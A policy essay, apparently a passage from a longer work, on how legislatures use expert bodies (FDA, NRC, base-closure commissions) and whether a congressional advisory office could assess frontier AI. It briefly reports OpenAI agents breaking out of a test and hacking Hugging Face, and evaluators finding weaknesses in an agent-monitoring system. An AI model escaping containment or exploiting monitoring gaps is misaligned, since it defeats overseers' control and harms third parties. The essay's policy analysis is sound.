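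People with AIDS helped change this by making the victims of delay visible. Hundreds protested outside the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route for drugs for serious diseases. That year, Congress also let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for agreeing to review drugs by set deadlines. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken at most 56,000. This suggests much of the earlier delay came from a shortage of staff, which Congress could fix without lowering the standard of proof. However, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later.

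The fees also made the agency dependent on the companies it regulates. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after ten of eleven outside advisers had said that the more favourable of two trials was not good evidence that it worked. The eleventh was uncertain. Three of the advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. The fees may not have influenced the decision, since patients' groups had also pressed for approval. But the case shows that regulators, like legislators, can ignore expert advice.

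### Was the nuclear regulator too cautious?

Five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, lead the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It began work in 1975, after Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

On 13 March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours, because engineers had found an error in the calculations used to check whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. Congress could hardly have passed a law that quickly, and an adviser could only have asked the owners to close plants that were earning them money.

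Fifteen days later, a reactor that was not one of the five partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on public health. But the NRC had licensed the plant and had not acted on a similar malfunction at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant later provided strong evidence that the NRC could be too lenient with industry. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the plant's reactor and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of metal lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to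 spare the owner money.

Most recent critics have accused the NRC of the opposite fault, excessive caution. According to President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the United States authorised the construction of 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without properly considering the drawbacks.

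The comparison does not show how much of the decline the NRC caused. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities expected in the 1970s. The NRC licensed the two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and they opened about seven years late at more than twice the expected cost. It licensed two of the same design in South Carolina that year, and their owners abandoned them after spending about $9 billion. Strict rules probably added to construction costs, especially when they changed during building, but a quick licence would not have made these projects cheap.

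Refusing to license a nuclear reactor can still lead to deaths if people burn coal instead. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. By Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson's 2007 estimates for Europe, generating that much from coal causes about 200 deaths, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 22 from gas and fewer than one from nuclear power. The harm from refusing a reactor therefore depends heavily on what replaces it, which a body responsible only for nuclear safety has little reason to consider.

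Congress addressed this in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. It told the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Elected politicians changed the agency's aim and left decisions about particular reactors to the experts, much as Christiano recommends.

The president's order went further, giving the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide on keeping an old one running. It also required staff cuts and a revision of all the NRC's regulations by November 2026. In March 2026 the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 completed or planned rule changes. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a single proposal of 553 pages. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said the order "was the catalyst" (NRC, 2026).

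Trump also wanted to shrink the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts. He could not abolish it, because Congress had established it by law. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC announced on 12 November 2026 that the committee would concentrate on new designs and important safety issues. The committee's chair supported the change, which should save time on familiar designs. But the experts may miss a fault in a design that everyone considers familiar. The FDA's experience also suggests looking carefully at reactors that the NRC approves just before its new deadlines.

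### Half a death

A dispute over radiation shows how a regulator can make value choices without a vote. For about 50 years, the NRC has required operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is below the legal limit. In July 2026 it proposed dropping this rule but keeping the limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Nieh said the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity".

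The old rule relies on the assumption that every dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. On a common estimate, a dose of one sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. Suppose a million people each receive a hundred-thousandth of a sievert, about as much as an American gets from nature in a day or two. The expected number of deaths is

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.5.

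If doses this small are harmless, the number is zero. Scientists can try to find out which is right, although an effect this small would be almost impossible to detect. But they cannot determine how much an operator should spend to prevent half a death. The NRC and the operators have been answering that question through how they interpret the word "reasonably". The president has now pressed them to answer it differently, and Congress has not voted on either answer.

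### A list that Congress could only reject whole

By the 1980s, the armed forces had more bases than they needed. Members of Congress often agreed in general but fought to keep the bases in their own districts open. After a 1977 law made closures slower and more public, the Pentagon closed almost no major bases for a decade.

Congress then turned to independent commissions. In the rounds from 1991 on, the Pentagon proposed a list of closures, and a commission held hearings and could change it. The president had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The president could veto that resolution, so Congress would usually have needed two-thirds of each chamber to save a single base.

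Congress never rejected a list. The first four rounds closed 97 major bases and were saving about $7 billion a year by the early 2000s. The rounds cost $25 billion altogether, according to Federal News Network, which is less than four years of savings at that rate.

The 2005 round was much less successful. It aimed mainly to reorganise the armed forces rather than to get rid of surplus property, which required a lot of new building. Government Executive (2013) reported that construction costs rose from an estimated $13.2 billion to $24.5 billion. The GAO found that the total cost had grown from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, while expected annual savings had fallen from $4.2 billion to $3.8 billion. Ignoring inflation, the round would take about nine years to pay for itself instead of five.

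The GAO also expected 75 of the 182 recommendations to lose money over 20 years. Members of Congress could not have removed those 75 even if they had identified them in time, because the rule that stopped them from rescuing their favourite bases also stopped them from correcting the commission's mistakes. In October 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list.

A commission also could not renew its own power. The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in 2015, but Congress did not authorise one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* (2015). Members with a base to protect already had a reason to refuse, and rising costs in the previous round had given all members a good argument for doing so.

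### Why politicians give power away

Base closure worked because members of Congress voted on the procedure before anyone knew which bases would be on the list. They could support savings in principle, and by the time a base in their own district was listed, it was very hard to back out. Economists call this a credible commitment, a promise that people believe because it is difficult to break. Drug companies also benefit from such a commitment, because a company has more reason to pay for a long trial if it knows that a rival with worse evidence cannot get a drug approved by lobbying a senator.

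The procedure also let members avoid blame. Those who lost a base could denounce the commission and vote against the list, knowing that it would probably take effect anyway. Congress could therefore do something unpopular that most members thought necessary. But voters who disliked the result found it harder to know whom to punish, and a legislature can use experts in the same way to avoid responsibility for decisions it ought to defend.

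Binding power does not always make decisions more cautious. Much depends on what happens if the experts do nothing.

| | If the experts do nothing | How elected politicians can intervene | The mistake this makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, 1938–1962 | The drug goes on sale after 60 days | Change the law | Letting a dangerous drug through |
| New drugs since 1962 | The drug stays off the market | Change the law | Keeping a useful drug from patients |
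| New reactors | Nobody may build the reactor | Change the law | Losing the benefits of a safe reactor |
| Base closures, 1991–2005 | The bases stay open | Reject the whole list within 45 days | Keeping bad recommendations on a good list |

Thalidomide nearly reached American pharmacies because the 1938 law let a company sell a new drug unless officials objected within 60 days. Kelsey had to keep objecting, and a busier or more timid reviewer could easily have let the deadline pass. Since 1962, drugs have needed approval before sale, so a slow reviewer now keeps them from patients. Congress can choose whether it would rather risk admitting harmful drugs or delaying useful ones, without having to judge any drug itself.

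### What the experts still depend on

Expert bodies with binding power still depend on politicians. Congress writes the laws they apply and controls their budgets, including whether they can charge fees. The president nominates their leaders. Companies and citizens can challenge their decisions in court. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority to regulate cigarettes, however harmful they were, because Congress had not given it any. Congress gave it that authority in 2009.

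The courts have recently reduced the independence of such bodies in two ways. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still consider the agency's view. They generally still defer to an agency's findings of fact. The FDA therefore still has most of the say over whether a trial shows that a drug works, but a judge decides whether a product legally counts as a drug. Congress can limit the effect by stating clearly which choices it is leaving to the agency. This is hardest with a new technology, because legislators often cannot foresee what the agency will have to decide.

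The other change concerns who can dismiss an agency's leaders. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent. They argued that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, so that voters know whom to blame. The three dissenters replied that some decisions, including those on nuclear energy, should not depend only on who is in office.

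After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the leaders of an expert body that can give orders to companies for reaching a conclusion he dislikes, whatever the law says. The case concerned only one commission, but *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes protections against dismissal at dozens of others as "on precarious legal footing". The NRC's commissioners have such a protection, but Trump had already dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history, but a new expert body could not easily claim the same exception. Congress could require more than a bare majority of commissioners for important decisions, but if the president had fired the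 members from the other party, that rule might stop the body from acting at all without making it more independent.

The *Slaughter* ruling changes little for the FDA, because the president could already dismiss its head at will. Kelsey had no such protection either, but she could resist the company because her superiors supported her and the law required it to prove its case. Both safeguards can survive the ruling, but a president who wanted a drug approved could look for an FDA head who would not support a reviewer like her.

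Advisers to Congress are in a stronger legal position. The majority in *Slaughter* wrote that if Congress wants independent agencies "to assist it with its functions, it may do so". An office like OTA could therefore remain free of the president's control as long as it only advised, but Congress could not turn it into a regulator. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the head of the GAO could not order binding spending cuts, because Congress could remove him.

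## Could an advisory office keep up with frontier AI?

Congress can legally employ an adviser independent of the president, but it is less clear whether such an adviser would be much use on frontier AI. The technology changes within months, and the companies that build it hold most of the evidence. Many experts have ties to those companies, and some discoveries are too dangerous to publish.

### A test solved before the report is finished

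FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI models. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

OTA usually took 18 to 24 months to produce a full assessment. If a committee had asked a similar office in July 2025 to assess AI's mathematical abilities, a report at that pace would arrive between January and July 2027, four to ten months after a model had solved nearly the whole test. The table compares this with faster kinds of advice.

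| Kind of advice | Time needed | Finished, if begun in July 2025 | Rise in the best score meanwhile | What the analysts give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under H.R. 10946 | 2 weeks | Mid-July 2025 | 3 points | New evidence and outside review |
| British POSTnote | 13 weeks | October 2025 | 20 points | Original analysis |
| Memorandum like OTA's on the polygraph | 9 months | April 2026 | 60 points | Wider questions, such as privacy, and policy options |
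| Full OTA assessment | 18–24 months | January–July 2027 | 93 points | Timeliness |

The fourth column is calculated as if the score rose evenly, by about 6.6 points a month. Real scores tend to jump when a company finishes a new model, so a briefing might stay accurate for months or go out of date the next day.

Mathematics is an extreme case. Other questions that matter to legislators change more slowly, such as who should pay when an AI system causes damage. An office could also do the slow part of a study in advance. It could spend a year working out what Congress might do if models became able to run a cyberattack without help, and what each option would cost. When a model came close to that ability, the analysts would only have to update the measurements.

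An advisory office can answer questions well in two weeks when the evidence already exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that lobbyists for AI companies are offering members of Congress draft bills. An analyst could tell a member within days which companies a draft's definition would cover, but could not find out in that time whether a new model was dangerous.

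An advisory office could also keep up by publishing interim findings. The International AI Safety Report, a review of research by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in full in January 2025. By that autumn its writers were publishing short updates because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. But Congress might act on an early finding that the analysts later withdraw, and frequent corrections would give the office's opponents an easy reason to distrust it.

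A standing team would save time at the start of a study because it would already know the field, as the directors of OTA's quickest studies did. But its members might grow attached to their earlier conclusions.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Working quickly does not help analysts who cannot see the evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gave outside evaluators access to its internal information and let them publish their conclusions.

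One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work.

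METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was far from certain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its published evidence includes an index of many test scores, which had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

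Readers cannot see most of the evidence that might have narrowed this range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. It had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Even the full evidence would not have settled the matter, because much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

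An earlier document, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, shows how much difference access can make. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. It was less sure in a private version that METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

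In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. A legislator who read only the public statement could easily have imagined a comfortable margin, even though the statement was not necessarily false.

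METR also worked fast, publishing its assessment 12 weeks after starting, slightly less time than POST needs for a briefing. The work took about half a person-year, whereas an OTA team of two to six analysts spent 3 to 12 person-years on a full assessment. METR's task was much narrower, since it studied one question at one company, and OTA would also have tried to set out what Congress could do. But if METR is right about the pace of progress, Anthropic now advances as much during an 18-month study as it used to in three years.

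### Evidence that legislators could not check

METR saw the data because Anthropic invited it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, had no invitation, and on 27 November he asked the company for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

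Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to withhold something from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private. This seems right, since a parliamentary committee does not build AI models, though a leak would reach companies that do. The members would still need somebody to explain the data, and a committee clerk is unlikely to know how to read a record of training runs.

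Seeing the evidence matters more in evaluating frontier AI than in an ordinary audit. Investors can rely on an auditor's opinion without reading a company's books, because accountants follow agreed rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Without settled methods, an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on judgment, and another team might interpret the same data differently.

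Publishing the data would let other teams examine it, but it might speed up Anthropic's competitors, which could make the danger worse. Congress could avoid this tradeoff by sending a second team of its own to examine the data in confidence.

It could also compel the company to hand over the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A revived OTA could issue the subpoena itself under the 1972 act if its board voted for one. Regulators already use this kind of power. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives in October.

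A subpoena is a limited research method because analysts have to know what to ask for, and a reluctant company may hand over only that. METR's staff could interview researchers and then look at more data. The threat of a subpoena would probably be most useful for persuading a company to offer that kind of access and keep offering it after an unwelcome finding.

### Experts with friends in the laboratories

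People who understand frontier AI well enough to assess it have often worked for the companies or know people who do. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at will.

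METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. It said openly that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold and that the company had removed key evidence. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, so it is less likely to need the companies' money. But Anthropic broadly agreed with the November findings, so they tested METR's independence less than a finding the company strongly rejected would.

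Governments have the same problem with their own advisers. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs its science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked the government whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

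An office that rejected everyone with ties to the AI industry would have few people who had trained a frontier model. OTA's practice of balancing opponents on a panel could work for AI if the office's own staff held no shares in AI companies and had to wait before taking a job at one. H.R. 10946 would let the office borrow scientists on leave from other jobs. They would bring current knowledge, but an analyst on leave from an AI company might be assessing the company they would soon return to.

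Advisers also need the companies' employees to speak frankly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information. All three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

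Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. A company may reasonably object if employees decide for themselves which secrets to share. OpenAI also did not shut out its critics altogether. Thirteen days after the announcement, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents.

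Even so, the three researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees at other companies may also become more careful about what they tell evaluators, whoever was at fault in the dismissals. Congress could reduce this fear by giving employees a legal right to discuss safety with its advisers, who would have to keep any trade secrets they learned confidential.

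### Advising on a secret

On 2 December 2026 three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Neither the government nor the companies wanted to explain the discoveries. The federal bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. But a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

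Both descriptions could be accurate if the danger is serious but some years away. Reporters could not immediately reconcile them, and a member of Congress would have had trouble too.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). Each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they had used and the exact dates. But they said the weaknesses do not affect the newest American standards, known as post-quantum cryptography because they are meant to resist quantum computers.

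*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a fuller and more alarming account. The companies and the Trump administration had discussed the subject since the summer, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei does not mention Congress. Its intelligence committees may have heard about the discoveries in secret, but most members probably learned of them when the public did.

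An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new standards, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now planned to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Congress controls the money for government computers, so it had to decide whether to pay for agencies to move faster too.

An adviser could help with that decision without knowing how to exploit the weaknesses or seeing the mathematics, which is the part most useful to an attacker. The adviser would need to know which systems were at risk, how sure the researchers were, and how soon a laboratory in another country might find the same thing. If the companies had told a few analysts with security clearances in the summer, those analysts could have warned committee leaders in private that 2030 might be too late. In public, they could have said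 only that the move was becoming more urgent and estimated its cost.

Outside scientists could not check the classified chapters of OTA's last missile defence report for mistakes. An office that advised on AI would often have the same problem with its confidential advice, and would have to rely on its own checks to catch errors.

An advisory office would also be a target for spies and thieves. Attackers stole a METR access key in March 2026 and used up a large amount of paid AI credit. In May, others searched METR's public systems for a way in but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A congressional office holding several companies' secrets would need at least as much protection.

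### Whom do the existing advisers serve?

Several bodies already advise governments on frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, as a British minister confirmed last December in a written answer, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The companies told two bodies about the cryptographic weaknesses: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is the institute's American counterpart, and the NSA. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models thoroughly.

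The United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Like Bengio's group, the panel reviews evidence and does not tell governments what to do.

| Adviser | Whom it mainly serves | What it can get from companies | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers | What they agree to share | Selected findings |
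| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The president's administration | What they agree to share | Selected findings |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and the public | Mostly published research | The full report and its updates |
| UN scientific panel | UN member states | Mostly published research | A yearly report |
| METR | The public | What each company allows | Conclusions, after any redactions |
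| A revived OTA | Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Most reports |

The two institutes have the best technical access of the government bodies, but they work for ministers and the president, an arrangement similar to the one Senator Bartlett complained about in 1963. The international panels are more independent of any one government, and their reports give legislators useful background, but the panels are unlikely to know what a company recently learned from an unreleased model.

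Congress can still ask all of these people to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate in September after AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a witness can share only what the companies allow, and does not stay to help the committee write the bill.

### The powers and staff an office would need

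The subpoena power in the 1972 act would solve part of the access problem, but using it would require votes from both parties on the board. An office for frontier AI would work better if the law also required the largest developers to answer its routine requests, so that the board had to vote only when a company refused. The office would still be advisory, since it could make a company explain a model but not change or withdraw it.

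The office should also have the final say over what it publishes. Companies could point out trade secrets and dangerous details before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, but the office would decide whether to remove them. The board could settle any dispute with a company. Staff who leaked secrets would need to face real penalties, because otherwise companies would have good reason to resist every request.

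The old act's ban on running test facilities would make it harder for the office to test AI models, because a company's lawyers could argue that the ban covers such tests. Congress could amend the ban, or the office could pay METR or another evaluator to run the tests. Amending the ban seems better, because an office that could not repeat a test itself would have to trust whoever ran it.

METR's work gives a rough idea of how many staff the office would need. Suppose it examined two questions at each of four companies twice a year. Those 16 assessments, at 27.5 person-weeks each, would take 440 person-weeks, or ten people working 44 weeks a year. Another ten might answer members' questions and develop policy options, and ten more could handle security, legal work and administration. At the GAO's average cost of about $283,000 per position, 30 people would cost roughly $8.5 million a year.

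That is more than the $6 million supporters have requested for a revived office covering all of science and technology. The true cost would probably be higher, because AI companies pay their researchers far more than Congress pays its analysts. SE Gyges's criticism implies that METR's team was too small for the job. Doubling the number of people on each assessment would raise the cost to about $11.3 million.

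## Which decisions about frontier AI should experts advise on, and which should they make?

An advisory office with good access could warn Congress that a new AI model was dangerous but could not stop the company from releasing it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, already has that power. American states have mostly required companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents.

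### Europe's experts can only raise the alarm

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce it, and the law presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Amendments published in July 2026 did not change this date, though they postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

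The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and require a company to reduce the model's risks. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article uses the word "request", but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's evaluators can see much more than METR saw at Anthropic. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the Commission's rules of procedure, allows them to ask for every level of access that a company's employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what they tested.

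The same rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the company has broken the law. The Commission therefore could not use this power against a dangerous model whose maker had met every legal duty. Such models are probably rare, because reducing systemic risk is itself one of those duties.

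Independent experts advise the Commission but do not make these decisions. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio, and reports that they held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. A majority of the panel can send an alert about a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the act. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* states only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

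The panel cannot demand documents from a company either. A third of its members must support a request, and the AI Office can turn it down. The EU therefore limits its experts to advising, although the officials they advise are not elected. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them and can dismiss them as a group.

Strong legal powers also need people to use them. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small. He cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. He also writes that, under an earlier law on large online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission has said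 it will usually start by talking to AI companies too, which is sensible when a company cooperates and there is time.

### What American law requires

California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage serious risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

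These laws give legislators and their advisers information they would otherwise lack, but incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. None of the laws requires a company to ask permission before it releases a model.

A federal law might replace much of this. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill and asked for comments before introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte later cosponsored the bill to revive OTA. A few days before the draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported.

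The main duties in Obernolte and Trahan's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company would publish a safety framework with its own risk thresholds, though the Secretary of Commerce could regulate them. An auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the company's safety work twice a year, with access to its staff and unredacted records. If the auditor learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the auditor would have seven days to tell the center, and the company would have another seven days to respond.

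The draft doesn't explicitly give anyone the power to halt a release. The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to obey the law, which would include following its own framework. A court could therefore probably stop a company from releasing a model that its framework ruled out, but it would have little basis for stopping a company whose framework made few commitments.

The fines are also small for a large company, at most $1 million a day for each violation. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion. A single violation of the American law would have to continue for more than four years to cost as much. The American duties would lapse three years after the law passed unless Congress renewed them.

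The draft asks private auditors to make a political judgment. They would assess whether a company had reduced the danger enough that "the anticipated benefits of a frontier model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The draft counts a foreseeable risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor can estimate the chance of such a disaster, but deciding what benefits would justify that risk is the kind of choice Christiano would leave to citizens and their representatives. The company would also choose its auditor, and the draft protects auditors from most lawsuits if a disaster happens.

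When companies give the center information, another clause forbids any government to use it "to regulate an activity of such entity". If a court applied this to the audits, officials might learn of a danger and be unable to act on it. The sponsors probably did not intend this, because the draft elsewhere directs the center to refer problems found in audits to the attorney general.

The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could override the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate what happens after a model is released.

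Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a stricter approach in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework is a one-page outline, so it leaves open how much risk would be acceptable and whether each new model would need approval. If each model did need approval, slow reviews would delay releases, as they do for new drugs.

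### The case for letting experts give orders

Some releases are impossible to undo. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can keep a copy, and an order to recall the model would achieve little. The only time to prevent harm may then be between the discovery of the danger and the release.

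Legislatures rarely act fast enough to use that chance, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close five reactors in two days. Delay also favours the company, because it only has to prevent a vote until release day.

A member of Congress who reads one neutral report may then hear from many company lobbyists paid to dispute it. A regulator with a clear legal duty can act without winning a vote. But companies lobby regulators too, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave way to the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

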